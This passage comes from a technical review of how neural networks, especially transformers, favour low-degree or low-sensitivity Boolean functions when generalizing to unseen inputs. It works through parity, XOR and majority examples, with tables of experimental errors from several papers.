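and hence x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1 on the seen domain. The right-hand side has degree 1, while XOR has degree 2.

| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | Intended: x₀x₁ | Low-degree fit: x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

At the missing corner, the low-degree fit gives −3, but the true value is +1. The squared error is 16 there and averages 4 over all four inputs. Taking the sign still gives the wrong answer, −1. In 0/1 notation, the sign of the low-degree fit is OR, which differs from XOR only when both bits are 1.

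Any other fit that depends only on these two bits is a blend of the two functions:

αx₀x₁ + (1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1)

Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. The blend returns 4α − 3 at the missing corner, so its sign is correct only if α is above 3/4. A network can therefore learn much of the intended function and still give the wrong answer on every unseen input.

### The minimum-degree interpolator

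Abbe and colleagues predict that many networks will learn the minimum-degree interpolator. Among the functions that fit the training data, this is the one with the least weight at the highest degree, with ties broken by the weight at the next degree down, and so on. For XOR, a blend has weight α² at degree 2, which is smallest at α = 0, so the minimum-degree interpolator is x₀ + x₁ − 1.

The definition uses the whole profile because several fits can have the same degree. Suppose two bits xᵢ and xⱼ are always equal in training and the target is xᵢ + xⱼ. Then 2xᵢ, 2xⱼ and xᵢ + xⱼ all fit and have degree 1. Their weights at degree 1 are 4, 4 and 2, so the profile selects xᵢ + xⱼ.

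There is always exactly one minimum-degree interpolator. To see why, suppose two different fits had the same lowest profile. Their average would also fit the data. If a parity has coefficients a and b in the two fits, its weight in the average is

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − ((a − b)/2)²

which is less than the average of a² and b² whenever a and b differ. At the highest degree where the two fits differ, the average would therefore have less weight than either of them, and above that degree it would have the same weight. Its profile would be lower than the supposed lowest one, which is impossible.

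A low degree profile doesn't imply small coefficients. XOR has a total weight of 1, while x₀ + x₁ − 1 has a total weight of 3. By Parseval's identity, the fit with the least total weight outputs zero wherever the data allow it, so if training only minimised total weight, it would choose α = 3/4 and return 0 at the missing corner. To learn the minimum-degree interpolator, training must penalise larger parities more strongly.

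### Why random features favour low degree

That penalty arises in the random-features model, a simplified neural network with one hidden layer. Its N hidden neurons have random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the output weights a₁, …, a_N. For an input of d bits, the model computes

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where σ is the activation function and the entries of wᵢ and bᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1/d. Each neuron's output is a function of the input bits, so it has its own Fourier-Walsh expansion. The argument of Abbe and colleagues has four steps.

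1. **Large parities are faint in every neuron.** By the same symmetry argument as for initial alignment, a neuron's expected squared coefficient on any one k-bit parity is at most of order d⁻ᵏ for fixed k. A condition on the activation function ensures that it is also at least of that order.
2. **Different parities do not interfere.** Flipping the sign of one random weight reverses a neuron's coefficients on the parities that contain the corresponding bit and leaves the others unchanged. The products of coefficients on two different parities therefore average to zero over the neurons. When N is large, the model can adjust each parity's coefficient almost independently.
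3. **Gradient descent finds the smallest output weights that fit.** Training starts with all the output weights at zero. Each gradient step moves them only in directions that affect the outputs on the training data, so they never acquire a component that is irrelevant to the fit. With squared error, they converge to the fit with the smallest sum of squares.
4. **The smallest output weights give the lowest degree.** Producing a coefficient c on a k-bit parity adds about c²dᵏ to the sum of squares of the output weights. When d is large, any saving at a higher degree outweighs whatever extra weight it requires at lower degrees.

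The third step is a standard fact about linear models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes it for linear regression and treats the claim that a small norm means simplicity as needing a separate argument. In the random-features model, the Fourier-Walsh expansion provides that argument, with simplicity measured by degree.

The XOR example shows how the costs work out. If the cost of weight on k-bit parities were exactly dᵏ, a blend with leakage α would cost

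d²α² + (2d + 1)(1 − α)²

This is smallest when α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)², which is about 0.12 for 15 bits and 0.05 for 40. The actual penalties also include constants that depend on the activation function, but in the paper's experiments the random-features model's leakage did shrink when the input grew from 15 bits to 40.

Irrelevant bits drop out for a similar reason. If a function that fits the data depends on them, averaging its output over all their settings gives another function that fits. Averaging removes every parity that contains an irrelevant bit and leaves the rest unchanged, so the new function has a lower penalty.

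The resulting theorem is that the learned function approaches the minimum-degree interpolator at every input as first the number of neurons and then the number of input bits goes to infinity. The theorem requires that the intended function and the rule defining the unseen domain depend on a fixed number of bits.

The rule can fail when the activation function doesn't meet the condition. If σ(z) = z², single bits and pairs appear equally weakly in the neurons, so training doesn't favor replacing a pair with single bits. ReLU is a milder exception. It makes three-bit parities about as hard to represent as four-bit ones, and the same holds for five and six bits, seven and eight, and so on. In one experiment with x₀ held at +1, a ReLU model replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, as the rule predicts, but gave x₀x₃x₄x₅ and its shorter substitute x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients.

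The theorem also gives little information about networks whose hidden layers learn. Random features approximate very wide networks whose hidden weights barely change during training, but other networks can learn features that make a parity of many inputs easy to represent.

### Linear networks

Abbe and colleagues also proved results for linear networks, in which every layer is trained but there is no activation function. These networks can compute only a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits, so the only way to lower the degree is to replace a bit that never changes in training with a constant.

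In a diagonal linear network, which gives each bit its own chain of weights, the coefficient on a bit frozen in the training data can provably be made as small as one likes by starting all the weights close enough to zero. At the start of training, the constant added at the output has a gradient of ordinary size, while each weight in a chain has a gradient proportional to the product of the other weights in that chain, which are tiny. The output constant therefore accounts for the frozen bit's contribution before the chain has time to grow, leaving almost no error to drive the chain's growth.

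The 2024 journal version adds a proof for fully connected linear networks with two layers. The proof assumes that the squared starting weights of the second layer have a larger sum than the squared starting weights and biases of the first. Common default settings violate this assumption because the first layer has many more weights. For deeper networks the result is a conjecture, though an experiment with four layers was consistent with it. As the starting weights shrank in that experiment, the last layer's bias accounted for almost all of the fit.

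### Experiments with 15 bits

The theorems don't cover the networks people mostly use, so Abbe and colleagues tested a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each input bit as a vector and uses attention to set how much information each position receives from every other. Theirs was encoder-only, so every position could receive information from positions before and after it. They compared it with a random-features model of 8,192 neurons on three target functions with 15-bit inputs, training on all the seen inputs. They ran each experiment ten times and tracked the learned function's coefficients.

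| Intended function | Unseen inputs | Minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ |
| x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| Sum of the 15 cyclic triples x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | The same sum, with x₀x₁x₂ replaced by x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 |

Both models learned coefficients very close to those of the minimum-degree interpolator on all three targets. On the first target, the coefficients of the three pairs ended near zero, and those of x₀, x₁ and x₂ ended near −1.25, 1.5 and 1. On XOR, the coefficient of x₀x₁ ended near zero, those of x₀ and x₁ near 1, and the constant near −1. On the third target, the x₀x₁x₂ term disappeared, while the other triples remained. The random-features model deviated slightly from the interpolator, as expected with only 15 bits.

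For the first target, the low-degree function fits the training data perfectly but returns the negative of the correct answer on every unseen input. This happens because x₀x₁ equals −x₂ on those inputs, and the other two pairs change sign in the same way.

The third target is a better test of the theory because both functions have degree 3, so degree alone can't predict which one the network will learn. Their profiles differ, since the substitution lowers the weight at degree 3 from 15 to 14. The intended function is also more symmetrical, because rotating all the bits by one place leaves it unchanged. The transformer still learned the less symmetrical function. Its average squared error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over the ten runs, which is close to the error of 8 for an exact minimum-degree fit (it returns 7 instead of −1 for the first triple on one input in eight).

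The preference for low-degree fits also appeared when models trained on only a small part of the seen domain. For XOR and three-voter majority hidden in 40-bit inputs, the training set was 32,768 random samples out of hundreds of billions of seen inputs. The random-features model again learned the low-degree fits, and so did the transformer, with some leakage. Ordinary fully connected networks also tend toward these fits but leak more.

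### A less exact result for transformers

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated the three tasks and the majority task with a smaller, four-layer transformer. Its errors were much smaller than an exact low-degree fit would produce.

| Task | Error of an exact low-degree fit | Error of the standard transformer | Error with a task-specific mask |
|---|---|---|---|
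| XOR | 4 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| Cyclic triples | 8 | 4.00 | 0.01 |
| Three-voter majority | 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Weighted pairs (unseen inputs only) | 19.25 | 14.98 | 5.44 |

(The errors are average squared errors over five runs. Those of the exact fits follow from the formulas.)

If the transformer's output on XOR depended only on the two relevant bits, an error of 1.41 would correspond to a leakage of about 0.4 and an output of about −1.4 at the missing corner. That output would still have the wrong sign, and the network's accuracy was in fact 0% on unseen inputs and 100% on seen ones. The result for cyclic triples is harder to interpret because that network had not fully fitted the seen inputs, reaching only 94% accuracy on them. The two groups used different network sizes and training schedules, and neither paper shows which difference caused the extra leakage. The minimum-degree interpolator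 correctly predicted the network's wrong answers on XOR, but not the size of its outputs.

Ma and colleagues then added a mask to the architecture, a set of adjustable numbers that raise or lower the attention between particular positions. For XOR, the mask initially let only the first two bits interact, and accuracy on unseen inputs rose to 100% in all five runs. The low-degree fit depends on the same two bits, so the mask had not simply hidden the shortcut's inputs. When they put the same pattern into the transformer's ordinary attention weights instead, training erased it and accuracy on unseen inputs stayed at 0%. A weak mask, at a quarter of the final strength, also had no effect on XOR's accuracy on unseen inputs.

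This method requires the designer to know in advance which bits should interact, as the paper acknowledges. A symmetry can serve the same purpose. When Abbe and colleagues penalised their transformer for changing its output after a random shuffle of the input bits, its error on cyclic triples fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The error fell even though most shuffles other than cyclic shifts change the intended function.

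Some training data may also make the intended rule easier to find. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on that cell and its neighbours. The transformers could recover a held-out pattern of an XOR rule, though not in every run. For two of the eight patterns, some runs learned a consistent alternative rule. More training and denser constraints in the data reduced the failures. In generalization on the unseen, by contrast, the data do not constrain the unseen outputs.

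### Inputs with more than two values

The preference for low degree is less reliable when inputs are not bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer to multiply two numbers, each of which could be −1, 0 or 1. At least one of them was always 1 in training. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 still fits, for the same reason as before, but the transformer converged to something very close to

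½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

which has degree 4. This looks complicated as a polynomial, but checking the nine possible inputs shows that it is simply the smaller of the two numbers. The network had learned a simple rule, though not one that is simple by degree. (The result came from a learning rate of 0.0001. At a tenth of that rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps.)

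A random features model can also depart from the rule. Suppose the target is the constant 1, x₁ always equals 1 in training, and every other input has at least three possible values. With the activation (1 + z)², the model converges to (2/5)x₁ + 3/5 instead of the constant. Bits are special because the square of a ±1 bit is always 1, so the only distinct monomials are parities, and the model can adjust their coefficients independently. For other inputs, x₁ and x₁² are different functions, and the neurons' contributions to different terms overlap.

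The exceptions depend on the activation, the size of the random weights and how the inputs are represented. On real-valued inputs with the same constraint as in the XOR example, Pushkin and colleagues found that a random-features model with ReLU neurons gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 0.955 each and x₁x₂ only 0.042. They also proved that the preference for low degree returns if the random weights are small enough and the activation is a polynomial with no missing terms. It also returns if the input values are represented as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, the natural generalization of ±1.

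### Why parity fails on longer inputs

Networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues studied a version of this failure in which every input has the same number of bits, but the training inputs contain at most r bits equal to −1. Parity is the product of the bits, and multiplying by +1 leaves a product unchanged, so the number of −1s acts as the length of the problem.

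They proved that for any intended function, exactly one function of degree at most r agrees with it on these inputs. No training input has more than r bits equal to −1, so the product of (xᵢ − 1) over any r + 1 bits is zero. Expanding this product lets us write a parity of r + 1 bits in terms of smaller parities, as in the XOR example, and repeating this removes every term above degree r. The result is unique because there are as many parities of at most r bits as there are training inputs.

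For a parity of k bits, with k larger than r, the replacement has a simple formula. If s of the k bits are −1, the low-degree fit returns

1 − 2C(s,1) + 4C(s,2) − … + (−2)ʳC(s,r)

where C(s,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from s. When s is at most r, the sum contains every nonzero term in the binomial expansion of (1 − 2)ˢ, which is (−1)ˢ, the correct parity. When s is larger, the sum stops too early. Take k = 10 and r = 5:

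| Bits equal to −1 | Parity | Low-degree fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | +1 if even, −1 if odd | correct |
| 6 | +1 | −63 |
| 7 | −1 | −321 |
| 8 | +1 | −1,023 |
| 9 | −1 | −2,561 |
| 10 | +1 | −5,503 |

The theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared error over all inputs. The low-degree fit has a constant term of size C(k − 1, r), while the parity has none, so by Parseval's identity the error must exceed the square of that term. For k = 10 and r = 5, C(9,5) is 126 and the bound is 15,876. The actual error, computed from the table, is 152,504, while a model that always returned zero would have an error of 1. The fit looks less bad when judged only by its sign, which is −1 on all 386 unseen inputs and correct for 130 of them.

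These figures describe the minimum-degree interpolator, and a trained network need not reach it. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers on the parity of all 15 bits, allowing at most 10, 9, 8, 7 or 6 of them to be −1. As the limit fell, the coefficient on the full parity shrank and the weight on smaller parities grew. The training set covered 94% of all inputs at a limit of 10 and 30% at a limit of 6. But the learned weight at every degree stayed below 2, while the exact low-degree fit for a limit of 6 has a constant term of 3,003, and so a weight of about 9 million at degree 0 alone. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the change, though not its size. The random-features theorem does not cover this case either, since it requires most of the input bits to be irrelevant. (The group also used the same effect to speed up learning,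 by training on inputs with few −1s first.)

In newer experiments on strings of varying length, transformers also generalised less well on parity than on other tasks. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) trained transformers to recognise strings in which the letter "a" occurs an even number of times and at most 2k times. On longer strings, accuracy was nearly perfect for k = 2, but fell to 93.1% for k = 4 and 84.2% for k = 8. On a majority task, accuracy stayed above 96% for every k tested.

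Besides a preference for low degree, another possible explanation is that the network cannot represent the higher-degree function. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures how much of the weight space solves a task exactly at a given input length. For the transformers it studies, this volume shrinks slowly for majority as inputs get longer, but for parity it is exactly zero beyond a certain length. Such a transformer cannot compute the parity of long strings however it is trained, because every additional 1 in the string must reverse the output. This limit does not apply to the 15-bit experiment, where the same network learns the full parity when it trains on every input.

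Limits on what a network can represent may also rule out shortcuts. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too. So if such a transformer can compute the intended function, any other that fits every string up to that length must compute the same function. The required length can be large, however, because the strings must be long enough to show the full range of both transformers' behaviour. By contrast, the theorem of Abbe and colleagues allows any function of the bits as an alternative, which is why a low-degree fit to parity exists for every limit r below k.

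## How strongly different architectures prefer simple functions

A network's architecture partly determines how closely it follows the minimum-degree interpolator after training. Researchers have studied this most in transformers, usually measuring simplicity by sensitivity (the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output) instead of degree.

### Sensitivity before and after training

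Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, which read their input one symbol at a time and update a memory after each. They first tested untrained networks on 20-bit inputs. When they drew the weights at random from a wide range, most of the transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity. The LSTMs' functions were more sensitive, though less so than functions with randomly filled truth tables. With the smaller starting weights typical in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower.

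This could also matter after training. If we drew random networks until one fit the training data, the data would rule out some functions but leave the relative odds of the others unchanged, so insensitive functions would keep their advantage. Gradient descent doesn't search this way, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which it found particular functions about as often as random sampling would.

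One experiment trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. The labels followed no rule, so any systematic difference between the networks' outputs on other strings came from the networks themselves. Both architectures learned insensitive functions first and more sensitive ones later. Once they fitted every label, the transformers' functions were consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

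The two architectures also succeeded on different parities. Given 30,000 examples, transformers struggled even to fit the parity of all 40 bits, while LSTMs learned it easily. When only four of the 40 bits mattered, the transformers learned the rule, but the LSTMs fitted every training example and scored about 50% on new ones.

Sensitivity is probably not the whole explanation. An LSTM can compute the full parity by keeping one bit in memory and flipping it whenever it reads a −1, but for a four-bit parity it must also keep track of which positions count. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the transformers' success on small parities. They also did not find that transformers settled on less sensitive functions when they trained both architectures to classify the sentiment of film reviews. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that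 the preference for low sensitivity makes transformers worse at learning from inputs that contain errors.

### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) traced transformers' preference for simple functions to the way attention combines information. Attention gives each position a weighted average over the others. If the weights are spread over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. Parity changes with every flip, so a network that computes it must magnify that small change enough to reverse its answer.

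A transformer can magnify small differences through layer normalization, which divides each position's vector by the spread of its entries. When the entries are nearly equal, the spread is tiny and the magnification is very large. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing the parity of n bits needs either more magnification or larger weights as n grows. If the weights stay bounded, the average squared magnification must grow roughly as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Majority has a sensitivity of only about √n, so it needs no such growth on average, although it does on inputs where the vote is nearly tied.

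A small random change to the weights usually spoils this magnification, and the network's sensitivity collapses with it. Hahn and Rofin measured the effect by sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a short distance in a random direction. For a network that returns ±1, they proved that in the limit of long inputs

sharpness ≥ sensitivity/n − a correction that shrinks exponentially with the network's width

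and that this holds however short the distance. (The vectors must have more than 12 times as many entries as the network has layers, which is typical.) For parity, sensitivity/n is 1, so even a tiny change to the weights ruins the function on long enough inputs. For majority and for functions of a few bits, the ratio falls to zero and the theorem predicts no fragility.

This gives two reasons to expect insensitive solutions. Fragile settings occupy little of the weight space, which is why untrained transformers rarely compute sensitive functions. Training also tends to settle where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Hahn and Rofin rely on other research for this second reason, because their theorem describes the loss landscape but not how training moves through it.

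The experiments agree with the theory for short inputs. As the input grew from 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of trained parity networks rose steadily. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely changed for networks trained on majority, the average of the bits, or the first bit alone. In networks learning the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

In a more direct test of how networks handle missing data, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs to random ten-bit functions. Each trained network then completed the truth table, and the completed table was less sensitive than the original. When they trained new networks on each full table, those that learned the completed one had flatter solutions. Sensitivity fell most with the fewest training examples, which constrain the network least.

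### Low sensitivity and low degree can disagree

Large parities add the most to sensitivity, and Hahn and Rofin point out that a function with much of its weight on them must therefore be fragile in a transformer. This only partly supports the low-degree rule, because the lowest-degree fit need not have the lowest sensitivity.

Hahn and Rofin extend sensitivity to outputs other than ±1 by counting each flip as a quarter of the squared change in the output. In the example of XOR with a missing corner, XOR and its low-degree substitute x₀ + x₁ − 1 both have a sensitivity of 2 by this measure. The least sensitive fit gives each unseen input the average output of the inputs one flip away. At the missing corner it returns −1, while the low-degree fit returns −3 and the correct answer is +1.

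The least sensitive fit would have an average squared error of 1 on XOR and 0.31 on three-voter majority. The standard transformer of Ma and colleagues had errors of 1.41 and 0.35, closer to this fit than to the low-degree one. But on the task with three weighted pairs, where the least sensitive fit would have an error of 8.56 on unseen inputs, the transformer was closer to the low-degree fit. The transformer of Abbe and colleagues was also closer to the low-degree fit on XOR. A network that had partly learned the intended function would also have intermediate errors, so these numbers don't show that training minimises sensitivity. For XOR, the difference between the two fits hardly matters in practice, since both give the wrong sign.

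### What transformers can express and what they learn

A transformer might fail on parity because no setting of its weights computes it, or because training doesn't find the settings that do. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot compute parity at every length. Each attention head outputs ratios of sums to which every input bit makes its own fixed contribution. The final answer depends on a fixed number of these ratios, so it reduces to a fixed set of polynomial inequalities in the bits. Such functions have sensitivity at most about √n on n bits, up to logarithmic factors, while parity has sensitivity n.

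In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity, but it had to encode each position as a fraction of the total length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer version with ordinary soft attention, no layer normalization, and position labels that don't depend on the length. Lack of capacity in the architecture therefore doesn't alone explain why transformers with several layers fail on parity in practice.

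The answer depends on what counts as computing a function. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) required the output to clear a fixed margin at every input length. Practical layer normalization adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid division by zero, which limits how much it can magnify its input. They proved that no transformer with this constant and bounded weights can meet that requirement for any non-constant function of bits.

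They then removed the constant and asked how much of the weight space each function occupies. They counted the inputs on which no single flip changes the output, rather than measuring average sensitivity. Majority has exponentially many such inputs, while parity has none. The function that returns the first bit also has none, because flipping that bit always changes the output, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. The paper proves that functions with fewer than N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs occupy zero volume, where N is the input length, D the size of the vectors and L the number of layers. Random starting weights will therefore almost surely not produce these functions.

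Kövér and colleagues call these functions unlearnable, which is true only for very long inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on single-bit functions of up to 700 bits and got near-perfect accuracy even with many wrong labels. For vectors of 256 numbers and 12 layers, the formula's minimum at 20 bits is about 20 million, but there are only about a million 20-bit strings, so the result does not apply to inputs that short. The functions can have zero volume at unlimited length and still be learned reliably at the lengths people test.

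### A bound based on sparsity and degree

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses flatness to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new inputs and its error on the training examples. The bound grows with ωD³, where ω is the number of parities in the intended function and D is its degree.

The proof starts with a hand-built transformer in which one attention layer averages the bits in each parity, a small network looks up the parity from that average, and another attention layer adds the parities together. Lintilhac and Shaikh calculated that the sharpness of this solution grows no faster than ωD³, and they also bounded the size of its weights. They then applied a PAC-Bayes theorem. Roughly, this theorem guarantees that a network will do about as well on new data as on its training data if its weights are small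 and random changes to them barely worsen its performance. The same guarantee applies to a trained network that fits the training data, is no sharper than the hand-built one, and has no larger weights.

Because ωD³ grows with the cube of the degree D, one large parity gives a much larger value than many small ones. A sum of ten two-bit parities gives 10 × 2³ = 80, while a single 20-bit parity gives 1 × 20³ = 8,000.

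The full bound is very loose. For ten two-bit parities on 20-bit inputs, it is useful only with about two billion examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of different inputs. When Lintilhac and Shaikh replaced one part of the formula with a measured value, 8,192 examples were enough. When they checked their main assumption, they found that trained networks had weights and sharpness about a hundred times smaller than those in the construction. They analysed parities of equal size with positive coefficients, the case where the formula is simplest.

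The bound also does not help to choose between an intended function and a shortcut that fits the whole seen domain, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Exceptions to the low-degree rule

Abbe and colleagues found several conditions that weaken the preference for low degree. One is the choice of activation function. ReLU features, for example, represent three-bit and four-bit parities about equally weakly. The reason is that ReLU returns z/2 + |z|/2, where z is the neuron's weighted input. The z/2 part contains only single bits and a constant. Without a bias, the |z|/2 part stays the same when every input bit flips, so it contains only parities with an even number of bits. Odd parities of three or more bits can therefore enter only through the bias, which behaves like an extra input bit fixed at +1. This makes a three-bit parity equivalent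 to a four-bit parity that includes the extra bit.

Other activations may remove the preference for simplicity. Networks trained on continuous inputs usually learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, and frequency plays a role similar to that of degree for bits. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) found that the preference for slowly varying patterns disappeared when ReLU was replaced with a "hat" function, a triangular bump. This result may not hold for networks trained on bits.

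Networks that learn their own features leak more weight to high-degree terms than the random-features model does. Abbe and colleagues tested a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a mean-field network, a very wide two-layer network scaled so that its hidden weights change substantially during training. Both kept part of the high-degree terms on the three 15-bit tasks. When the XOR task grew from 15 input bits to 40, the random-features model's leakage shrank, but theirs and the transformer's did not. This is expected if these networks learn which bits matter, since the number of irrelevant bits then makes little difference.

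Large learning rates increased the fully connected network's leakage. On XOR, the leakage stayed below 0.5 at every rate that allowed stable training, so the network still gave the wrong answer at the missing corner.

The rule can also fail when the target uses most or all of the input bits. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on x₀x₁x₂x₃ with x₀ frozen at +1. When the input contained only those four bits, the transformer almost recovered the intended function instead of the simpler x₁x₂x₃. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the low-degree solution. But the low-degree prediction held for the cyclic-triples target, which depends on all 15 of its bits, possibly because its terms and its unseen domain are small relative to the input.

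Causal attention produced a less predictable exception, in which the same logical task could lead to different solutions depending only on where its bits appeared. Causal attention, used in most language models, lets each position receive information only from earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues imposed this restriction, removed the labels that tell a transformer where each bit is, and trained on products of two bits among 16, with one of the two frozen at +1. Leakage was 0.55 when the pair came first and its first bit was frozen, and 0.47 when the pair came last and its last bit was frozen. In the other six arrangements it was at most 0.15. A leakage of 0.55 is just enough to get the sign right when the frozen bit changes. Restoring the position labels reduced the two large values to 0.17 and 0.01.

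### Changing the preference

Ma and colleagues' attention mask is one way to change the preference for simple functions, and it also worked on tasks other than XOR. They compared it with a mask that started from random values and with a task-shaped mask that stayed fixed during training.

| Task | Default accuracy on unseen inputs | Random mask | Task-shaped mask, fixed | Task-shaped mask, adjustable |
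|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Cyclic triples | 4% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Three-voter majority | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

(Averages over five runs.)

The random mask has as many parameters as the task-shaped one, so extra parameters don't explain the improvement. The task-shaped mask adds information about the answer's structure. For majority, Ma and colleagues designed it to suppress the pairwise interactions that the low-degree fit depends on, which required knowing the shortcut as well as the intended function. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find the intended function in a suitably arranged transformer, but it doesn't show that training can produce that arrangement.

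Such knowledge can also reduce how much data is needed. When trained on 3% of all possible three-digit multiplication problems, the default transformer got 6.5% of complete answers right and the masked one got 77.5%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that what the mask should look like for language is much less clear.

The symmetry penalty of Abbe and colleagues needs less specific knowledge. Comparing a network's outputs before and after a shuffle requires no labels, so the inputs can come from the unseen domain. If the intended function has the symmetry, the penalty carries information from seen inputs to unseen ones. In the three-voter example, shuffling (+1, −1, −1) gives the unseen input (−1, −1, +1), so the correct answer carries over. But no shuffle of a seen input gives (−1, −1, −1), so symmetry doesn't determine the output there. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't help with the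 missing corner of XOR.

A Walsh-Hadamard regularizer directly penalises functions with many substantial Fourier-Walsh coefficients during training. The Walsh-Hadamard transform computes all of these coefficients from the function's outputs. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) found that such a penalty led networks to solutions with few substantial coefficients even when data were scarce, in experiments that included measurements of a fluorescent protein.

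Preferring few parities is different from preferring small ones. A common way to favour few coefficients is to penalise the sum of their absolute values. For XOR this sum is 1, while for x₀ + x₁ − 1 it is 3, so a strict minimiser would choose XOR and get the missing corner right. On three-voter majority the penalty cannot decide. Majority has a sum of 2, but so does

(1 + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

which follows voter 3 when the other two disagree and otherwise returns +1. It fits every seen input and is wrong on both unseen ones. A sparsity penalty therefore replaces one assumption about the intended function with another.

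### When other data constrain the missing case

Sometimes the training data contain indirect evidence about the missing case, as with the 101-cell automata in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. In the simplest rule, each cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and its two neighbours' current values. Three cells can form eight patterns, and the experiment withheld the correct output for one of these patterns wherever it occurred.

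Similarity to the training examples does not help, because changing one cell of the hidden pattern flips the output. The paper proves that nearest-neighbour, kernel and decision-tree methods all fail. The minimum-degree interpolator would also fail, because fitting the seven visible patterns without the three-bit parity term gives −7 times the correct value on the eighth.

The transformer had to predict four steps in a row, using its predictions for each step as the input to the next. If it gets a hidden pattern's output wrong, that cell's value affects the correct outputs for itself and its two neighbours at the following step. Those outputs have labels unless the cells' own neighbourhoods match the hidden pattern, and where there are labels, the earlier mistake shows up as an error. Treating the hidden values as unknowns in a system of XOR equations confirmed that there was enough information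 to determine them. One step determined none of them, while two steps gave about 31 equations for every 12.5 unknowns and always determined them all.

Recovering the hidden entry was still difficult. Only 8 of 80 runs did so after 50 passes through the data. When training lasted 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns that had failed at first. The wrong entry usually persisted until the network was right on about 85% of the visible cases, probably because its other mistakes had hidden the evidence until then.

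Rules with five input cells have 32 patterns, which provide more evidence. For one such rule with eight patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7% on the hidden patterns. Only one run in ten succeeded when the network rounded its predictions to 0 or 1 between steps, which makes it harder to trace an error back to its source. No runs succeeded with single-step training, and accuracy was 63.1%, about the same as always guessing the more common output.

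These results are consistent with a preference for low degree. Under single-step training, a network can get the hidden patterns wrong and still fit all its data. Over several steps, the same mistakes cause errors on labelled cells, so the simpler function no longer fits perfectly and training can move the network away from it.

The paper reports similar behaviour in a task that chains two operations on six-bit numbers. A transformer was trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and tested on the remaining one. In the four cases analysed in detail, accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 28% to 73%, while nearest-neighbour prediction scored zero. This is a weaker test of learning an unseen rule, because the training data included both operations in other pairs and the network only had to combine them.

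## When a shortcut is right most of the time

Most real shortcuts fail on some of the training data. If a few of the cows in a training set stand on sand, a network that relies on grass gets them wrong, and those errors push its weights away from the shortcut. The strength of that push depends on the minority fraction μ, the share of training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Qiu and colleagues instead use λ = 1 − μ, so a λ of 0.9 means a minority fraction of 10%.

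### Two functions in one dataset

In their dataset, the intended function and the shortcut depend on separate groups of bits. If at least one of the two functions returns +1 and −1 equally often, the label's correlation with any parity χ_S is

(coefficient of the intended function on S) + (1 − 2μ) × (coefficient of the shortcut on S)

To a learner that uses correlations, the data therefore look like the intended function plus a weaker copy of the shortcut. The copy gets weaker as μ grows and disappears when μ reaches 50%.

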